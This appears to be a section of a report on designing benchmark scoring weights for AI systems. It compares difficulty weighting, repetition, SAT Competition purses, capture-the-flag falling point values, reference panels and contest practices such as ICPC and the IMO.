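If there is no noise, or the laboratory doesn't mind risk, the best weight is the social value $w$. Otherwise the best weight is lower, because a laboratory that may get nothing for its work needs a larger expected reward to put in the same effort. The reduction is greater for problems that are harder to improve. With $rs = 1$, the best weight is 80% of the social value for a problem that is easy to improve ($x = 4$) and 50% for one that is hard to improve ($x = 1$).

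This result doesn't support giving problems more weight just because they are difficult. If two problems have equal value and noise, the one that is harder to improve should count for less. In the example, it would need to be 1.6 times as valuable to deserve the same weight. A problem that current systems fail isn't necessarily hard to improve, since a small amount of the right training may be enough. The original research problems at the start of this section may well deserve more weight, but because of the value of solving them rather than their difficulty. Equal weights are best in this one-problem analysis only if value and the ratio of improvability to noise are the same for every problem, or if differences in the two happen to cancel.

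With many problems, the formula also accounts for training that improves several at once. Suppose the same training improves two problems equally, society values only the first, and the first is four times as noisy. The formula then gives the second problem four times as much weight. Training for either has the same effect, so the designer should give more weight to the one that shows the effect more reliably. A weight set this way wouldn't indicate how valuable or difficult the problem is.

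Haupt and colleagues then audited OLMES, a standard collection of benchmarks that includes MMLU, HellaSwag and several mathematics sets. They estimated value from a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over their tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. They used a language model to match a sample of the benchmark problems with kinds of work. To estimate the effort needed for improvement, they used a family of models with 4 billion parameters and varying amounts of training. To estimate noise, they compared models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random starting conditions.

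Only 6% of the matches, weighted by relevance, were to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. Between 27% and 29% were to activities where they wanted little or no AI. In a sample of 317 problems, each of the 52 mathematics problems ranked below at least one general-knowledge problem on both measures of worker preference. Weighting by these preferences would therefore give mathematics less weight, other things being equal. But the survey leaves out students, consumers and scientists, who may have more use for mathematics.

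Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, was the cheapest way to improve 50% of the problems. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35% and more pretraining for 14%. The problems that respond best to pretraining cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those that respond best to fine-tuning. Haupt and colleagues conclude that equal weights would steer laboratories towards problems that are cheap to improve, and that better weights would reduce this distortion. Their formula doesn't clearly support this, because it also favours cheap improvements when value and noise are equal, and it is sensible to spend effort where it achieves most. Equal weights cause a distortion only if the expensive problems are worth more or the cheap ones are noisier, and the cost figures alone don't establish either.

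The audit also found large differences in noise. HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, was about three times as noisy as MMLU even after allowing for difficulty. The formula would give noisier problems less weight, but this may not hold when laboratories compete. In an extension with two laboratories racing for a prize, Haupt and colleagues find that the number replacing $r$ can be negative when the prize is large. The race then makes laboratories work harder than the improvement is worth, and giving relatively more weight to noisy problems weakens that incentive.

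Haupt and colleagues don't calculate a full set of optimal weights, so the audit doesn't show how much those weights would differ from equal ones or whether using them would change any model's rank. They also don't consider what a tested system could infer from the weights. The weights might reveal which problems are hard if the most valuable problems tend to be those that current systems can't solve.

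## Can a test reward hard problems without marking them as hard?

The simplest way to make hard problems count for more, without printing higher point values beside them, is to include more of them. Halmes proposed this for tests in which an able group fails something easy. Suppose a test has three easy problems worth 1 point each and one hard problem worth 3. A system that solves the hard problem with probability 0.4 earns an average of 1.2 points from it. If the designer replaces it with three hard problems worth 1 point each, and the system solves each with probability 0.4, the average is still 1.2 points. Hard problems account for half of the six available points in both versions.

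The version with three hard problems also measures ability better. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of the points from hard problems is 0.85 instead of 1.47, because a lucky or unlucky attempt changes the total by only one point. This works only if the problems are different. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) reports a simulation in which each ability kept the same total weight. Adding exact copies of a measurement left the error in the estimates unchanged, while adding new measurements reduced it.

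A system can count the hard problems and work out that they make up half of the score, but it has to recognize them first, so it can't use the count to identify them. However, if it knows that the designer repeats the hard kind, and it sees three similar problems among many dissimilar ones, it can guess that those three are hard. The designer can avoid this by varying the hard problems or by repeating some easy kinds too.

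Repetition has a more serious limitation when problems share a budget: it changes what the score measures but gives a system no more reason to attempt a hard problem. In the earlier example with six problems, the hard one took 8 of the 10 available units of work and was worth attempting because it earned 6 points. If the designer replaces it with six hard problems and makes every problem worth 1 point, each hard problem still takes 8 units but earns only 1 point. The best plan is then to skip the hard problems and solve the three easy ones and the two medium ones.

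### Accidental repetition

Designers can also change weights unintentionally through repetition. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability estimate per model. It uses a model's average score on each benchmark, not its results on individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight without adding any questions. In a plain average of ten benchmarks, splitting one raises its share from 10% to 18%.

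Lin and Lin measured how much duplicate benchmarks can change a ranking. They collected developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, added four exact copies of one benchmark, and ranked the models again, repeating this for eight benchmarks in turn. When models were ranked by the plain average of their standardized scores, the copies moved a model by a mean of 5.9 places. The shift was this large partly because the average model had scores on only about 15 of the benchmarks. For a model with 15 scores, four copies raise one benchmark's share of the average from 7% to 26%.

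When Lin and Lin fitted a response curve to each benchmark and weighted the benchmarks equally, models moved by an average of 1.9 places. When they also gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, models moved by an average of 0.6 places. Reducing the weight of similar benchmarks is useful if the similarity is accidental. But a test designer may include several hard problems of the same kind to give them extra weight, and applying this correction to the problems within the test could cancel that weight.

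### Weights that come from the results

Post hoc weights are calculated after the test, so they can't reveal during it which problems are hard. Beforehand, the designer announces only the rule for calculating them.

The SAT Competition used such a rule for years. It compares solvers, which are programs that determine whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. The SAT Competition's *Overview of the competition* (2005) describes a system of "purses", a term from horse racing. Each formula normally has a purse of 1,000 points, which the successful solvers share equally. If $P_i$ is the set of formulas that solver $i$ solves and $k_p$ is the number of solvers that solve formula $p$, the solver earns

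$$\sum_{p \in P_i} \frac{1000}{k_p}.$$

With 40 solvers in the competition, a formula that two of them solve earns each 500 points, and one that 30 solve earns each 33. The organizers considered this a natural way to reward hard problems without choosing arbitrary weights. A formula that nobody solves adds no points to any score, so it can't affect the ranking.

There were two other kinds of purse. One rewarded speed, and the successful solvers shared it in proportion to $T/(1+t)$, where $T$ is the time limit and $t$ is the time taken, both in seconds. A solver that took 9 seconds got ten times as much as one that took 99. The other purse rewarded breadth, and all solvers that solved at least one formula from a given family shared it equally.

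Purse scoring could change which solver won. The SAT Competition (2009) later published three tables comparing purse scores with the number of formulas solved. In one, the solver TTS had the highest purse score, 36,457, after solving 37 formulas, while MiniSat solved 71 and scored 24,601. In another, the solver with the highest purse score had solved 203 formulas and the runner-up had solved 231. In the third, the same solver won by both measures. Purse scores combine several criteria, so solving formulas that few others solved may not explain all of these differences.

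The organizers reported the criticism that the order of two solvers can depend on whether a third competes. Suppose solver A alone solves three formulas and solver B alone solves two others, so A leads by 3,000 points to 2,000. If solver C enters and solves the same three formulas as A, A's score drops to 1,500, putting B ahead. The table in which a solver with 203 formulas came first may show this effect. It lists purse scores for three versions of one competing solver, adaptg2wsat, which probably solved many of the same formulas and so reduced each other's shares.

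For 2009 the organizers of the SAT Competition wanted a score that depended only on the formulas, the time and memory limits and the hardware. In at least one track that year, according to the SAT Competition's *SAT 2009 Competition* (2009), they ranked solvers by the number of formulas solved and broke ties by total time. The SAT Competition (2026) scores solvers by average running time, counting an unsolved formula as twice the time limit. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, solving a formula in 10 seconds rather than leaving it unsolved lowers the total by 1,990 seconds, while solving it in 900 seconds lowers it by 1,100. This rule gives no bonus for solving formulas that few other solvers can solve, and if anything it favours easy ones.

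Difficulty now affects scores mainly through the choice of formulas. Each team in the main track must submit 20 new ones. At least ten must take MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. A sister competition for pseudo-Boolean problems (linear inequalities with variables that are 0 or 1) limits the number of easy ones. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* defines a problem as easy if five representative solvers, three of the strongest and two of the weakest from the previous competition, can each solve it within 60 seconds. The organizers adjust the mix of problems and leave the weights alone, which is close to what Halmes recommended.

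Some competitions still use scores that depend on the other entrants. In the MiniZinc Challenge, a contest for programs that solve scheduling and similar problems, some entries can't win prizes but also affect the scores (MiniZinc, 2026).

### Point values that fall during a contest

Solvers in the SAT Competition have a separate time limit for each formula, so they don't have to decide which ones to attempt. Teams in capture-the-flag contests do. They attack deliberately vulnerable software and submit a hidden piece of text, the flag, to prove that they succeeded. Many of these contests lower the value of a challenge as more teams solve it. CTFd's *Dynamic Value* gives the formula used by CTFd, a platform for running such contests:

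$$v(n) = v_0 - (v_0 - v_{\min})\,\frac{n^2}{d^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of teams that have solved the challenge, $v_0$ is its initial value, and $d$ is the number of solves at which it reaches its minimum value, $v_{\min}$. The platform rounds the result up and never sets the value below the minimum. Every team that has solved the challenge gets its current value, so earlier solvers lose points when the value drops. BSidesSF (2026) warns players that their scores may go down for this reason.

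SHEcurity CTF's *Scoring Formula* (2026) uses a simpler rule that subtracts 10 points for each additional solve. The table compares it with CTFd's formula and with an equally shared pool of points. All three start at 500 points. The SHEcurity and CTFd values have a minimum of 100, and $d$ is 50 for CTFd.

| Teams that solved it | Share of a purse | CTFd | SHEcurity CTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
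| 10 | 50 | 484 | 410 |
| 25 | 20 | 400 | 260 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

The formula greatly affects how much a rarely solved challenge is worth. If each challenge's solvers split the same number of points, a challenge with one solver earns that person ten times as much as a challenge with ten solvers would. Under CTFd's formula, it earns only 3% more.

If all challenges start at 500 points, their values reveal nothing about difficulty at first. A few hours later, a team that can't judge difficulty can sort the challenges by current value and start with the lowest-valued ones. The values therefore reveal more as the contest goes on, which helps teams that wait. In EC-Council's *Challenge Scoring System*, the values reveal something about difficulty from the start, because they initially range from 10 to 500 points depending partly on difficulty.

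Falling values can also affect how teams treat each other. MITRE's *Scoring System* covers a contest in which student teams design secure systems and attack each other's designs. MITRE can't tell in advance how hard a flag will be to capture, and it considers manual judging neither fair nor feasible, so it bases a flag's value on how quickly teams capture it and how many succeed. A flag gains value until the first capture, and the teams that capture it then share the points, with larger shares for faster teams. A team might therefore gain by waiting to submit a flag it has found, so MITRE gives a bonus for the first capture to discourage hoarding.

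Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2020 QUALS* (2020) describes a challenge whose requirements became easier over time until the first team solved it. Every later team then had to meet the same standard as that team. The organizers pointed out that a skilled team should solve it early, while the standard was high, because fewer teams would then succeed and each solution would be worth more. The scoring therefore rewarded teams for keeping the problem hard for others, as well as for solving a hard problem.

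Most of these problems disappear if each AI system takes a test on its own and never sees the current values or anyone else's results. The weights then reveal nothing beyond what the system can infer from the rule.

### Planning for weights that don't exist yet

A system with a shared budget still has to plan for weights it can't see, and with purses those weights depend on other systems' plans. Suppose each of the six problems in the earlier test has a purse of 1,000 points. If twelve systems take the test and all of them solve the easy problems, six solve the medium ones and two solve the hard one, each solver gets about 83 points for an easy problem, 167 for a medium one and 500 for the hard one. These shares have the same ratio as the values of 1, 2 and 6 in the earlier example, where the best plan was the hard problem and two easy ones.

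But if all twelve systems choose that plan based on these shares, each gets only 83 points for the hard problem. No system has then solved the medium problems, so one that chose those instead would have gotten 1,000 points for each. The best plan depends on guessing which problems the other systems will choose, which has little to do with solving problems or judging their difficulty. The number of solves also becomes a poor measure of difficulty, because it depends partly on how many systems tried the problem.

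The designer can avoid this by calculating the weights from a reference panel, a fixed group of systems that attempt every problem with a separate budget for each problem. A new entrant then can't change anyone else's score. The designer also knows the weights before the test and can keep them private. But a tested system still has to predict which problems the panel failed, and an otherwise good planner may get this wrong. If the designer publishes the weights afterwards, as Gao and colleagues did with InfraBench, later systems may find them.

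When each problem has its own budget, a system's best behaviour doesn't depend on the weights, so keeping a panel's weights private has no real disadvantage. If problems share a budget, private weights still hide which problems are hard, but they give systems a less clear goal.

### Ranking on one score and publishing another

A designer can keep the goal clear by publishing two scores. The designer tells the system that all problems count equally and ranks it on the leaderboard by the fraction it solves. The designer also publishes a difficulty-weighted score or an estimate of ability. This second score can't reveal which problems are hard during the test, because nothing the system sees depends on it.

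The pseudo-Boolean competition (PB Competition, 2026) already publishes two rankings, though for a different reason. Its main ranking is based on average running time, with the same penalty for unsolved problems as in the SAT Competition. Its older ranking, which counts definitive answers and uses time only to break ties, is now secondary.

Ho and colleagues' capability estimates would work as a second score for a collection of benchmarks. The researchers fitted the two-parameter curve to ordinary scores, treating each benchmark as a single problem, so nobody had to tell the models anything new. GPT-5 got an estimate of 2.65, o3 got 2.51 and the original GPT-4 got 1.60. The main advantage of the estimates is that readers can use them to compare models that took different benchmarks. If all the models took the same test and the Rasch model held, ability estimates would rank them in the same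 order as the number of problems solved.

The designer shouldn't rank systems by the second score alone if the problems share a budget. Suppose two equally able systems are told in the prompt of the six-problem test that every problem counts the same. The first follows the best plan for equal weights, which earns 7 points under the difficulty weights. The second ignores the instructions and solves the hard problem and two easy ones, for 8 points. Ranking by these points would put the second system above the first, which followed its instructions perfectly, even though neither was told to maximize them.

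For the same reason, we can't tell from the 7 points how well the first system could have done with difficulty weights. To find out, the designer could run the test a second time and announce the weights. A language model without memory between sessions could take both versions, and each score would match the goal stated in that version's prompt. This requires twice as much testing, and the weights would reveal which problems are hard, but only in the second run.

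It may be better to publish results by difficulty, such as 3 of 3 easy problems, 2 of 2 medium and 0 of 1 hard, so that readers can apply their own weights. If a benchmark publishes two scores and the difficulty-weighted one gets most of the attention, developers will train for it, even if the prompt says the problems have equal weight.

### Shuffled and noisy weights

Halmes claims that only equal or random weights reveal nothing about difficulty, but the thesis doesn't develop the idea of random weights. A designer could assign a set of point values, such as 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 6, to the problems at random. As in Fan and colleagues' exams with random points, the values wouldn't reveal which problems are hard, but the test would still measure whether a system responds to value.

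Shuffling the point values doesn't reward success on hard problems, because an easy problem is just as likely to get a high value. In the six-problem test, the hard problem has only a one-in-six chance of getting the 6 points, and skipping it is the best plan otherwise. The score is also harder to interpret. A perfect planner earns between 8 and 12 of the 13 points depending on the shuffle, so a raw score of 8 doesn't show whether the system planned well. To account for this, the designer can compare each score with the best possible one for that shuffle, or average over many shuffles.

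Unequal weights add noise too. In the earlier example of a system with a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score rises from 5 to 5.8 percentage points if a random half of the problems count four times as much as the rest. An equally weighted test with 74 problems would be about as noisy.

A designer can also use weights that only partly follow difficulty. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard. The designer first assigns 1 point to each easy problem and 4 to each hard one, then switches each problem to the other value with probability $e$. The table shows the average values and how much each value reveals about difficulty.

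| Chance of a swap | Average points, hard | Average points, easy | Leak per problem, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

As the chance of a swap rises toward 50%, the leak shrinks much faster than the hard problems' advantage. At a 40% chance, hard problems keep a fifth of their original advantage, while only 3% of the leak remains. (Near 50%, the advantage is proportional to $1-2e$, where $e$ is the chance of a swap, and the leak is proportional to $(1-2e)^2$.) Moving the two values closer together without swaps wouldn't achieve this, since readers could still identify both tiers from values of 2.8 and 2.2.

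Swapping gives many problems the wrong value. At a 40% swap rate, two out of five easy problems are worth 4 points. Hard problems are still worth slightly more on average, but those easy problems are the best opportunities on the test, and a sensible system with a limited budget will go for them. The designer should make the swaps once and keep them. If the designer repeated them for every run, somebody who saw the values from 25 runs could guess each problem's difficulty from its more common value and be right about 85% of the time.

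### What human contests do

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives equal credit for every problem. According to KTH's *Explanation of the scoring and scoreboard in ACM-ICPC contests*, ties go to the team with the lower total time. Each solved problem adds the number of minutes from the start of the contest to the correct solution, plus 20 minutes for each earlier wrong attempt.

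When a test adds up the times at which a team finishes each problem, counted from the start, judging difficulty is valuable even for a team that will solve everything it tries. If one problem takes 20 minutes and another 60, doing the short one first gives a total of 20 + 80 = 100 minutes, while the other order gives 60 + 80 = 140.

Contests differ in how much the problem order reveals about difficulty. TU Eindhoven's *ACM-ICPC-Style Contest Rules Summary* warns that problems may vary considerably in difficulty and come in "random" order. Regional contests in Japan used to put the easier problems first. ICPC Japan (2017) kept this order for the first three problems and randomized the rest. In a later contest with twelve problems, described in ICPC Japan's *Information from the Judges*, only the first two were in order of difficulty. This gives weak teams somewhere to start, while strong teams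 still have to work out which of the remaining problems are hard.

At the 2025 World Finals, a problem's letter did not indicate its difficulty. On the ICPC (2025) scoreboard, the top two teams both solved the last problem, L, within 19 minutes, while none of the top three solved C.

Teams can still learn about difficulty from each other. The scoreboard shows which problems each team has solved, and the rules of a contest at Bucknell University include the hint to look around the room and see what everyone else has solved. Equal credit and random order therefore hide difficulty well only at the start of a contest. An AI system that takes a test alone can't learn about difficulty this way.

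The same World Finals also show that equal credit can reward hard problems quite strongly. St. Petersburg State University won with eleven solved problems, one more than the University of Tokyo. It solved problem G, which neither of the next two teams solved, 298 minutes into a contest that typically lasts 300. Without G, it would have tied Tokyo at ten problems and lost on total time, with 1,140 minutes to Tokyo's 1,116. When the leading teams all solve the easy problems, the hard ones decide the order without any extra weight. This doesn't help compare weaker teams, or teams that fail different easy problems.

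All six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad are worth 7 points, but their positions still indicate which are hard. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, usually in order of increasing difficulty, so problems 3 and 6 tend to be the hardest. Anyone who knows this convention knows the likely order of difficulty on each day before reading the problems.

In standard rounds on the programming site Codeforces, the organizers set point values in advance, with higher values for the problems they expect to be harder, and contestants see these values beside the problems. This gives contestants a clear goal and an incentive to attempt hard problems, which suits a contest that mainly measures programming skill. A benchmark that also aims to measure how well a system judges difficulty can't display such values, because they would reveal which problems are expected to be hard.

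The table compares the alternatives to printed difficulty points for a test with a shared budget.

| Method | What it reveals about difficulty | Does the system know its goal? | Reward for hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points printed by difficulty | The tiers or the full order | Yes | High |
| Equal weights | Nothing | Yes | Only as much as the mix of problems provides |
| More hard problems, equal weights | Nothing, unless they look alike | Yes | A larger share of the score, but no extra reason to attempt one |
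| Purses or falling values, shown live | More and more during the contest | Partly, because values depend on rivals | High for rare successes |
| Private weights from a reference panel | Nothing beyond the rule | Partly, because it has to predict the weights | High, if it predicts them well |
| Equal weights for ranking, with a second score | Nothing during the test | Yes | Visible to readers, but no effect on rank |
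| Shuffled weights | Nothing | Yes | None on average |
| Difficulty weights with many random swaps | Very little | Yes | Low |
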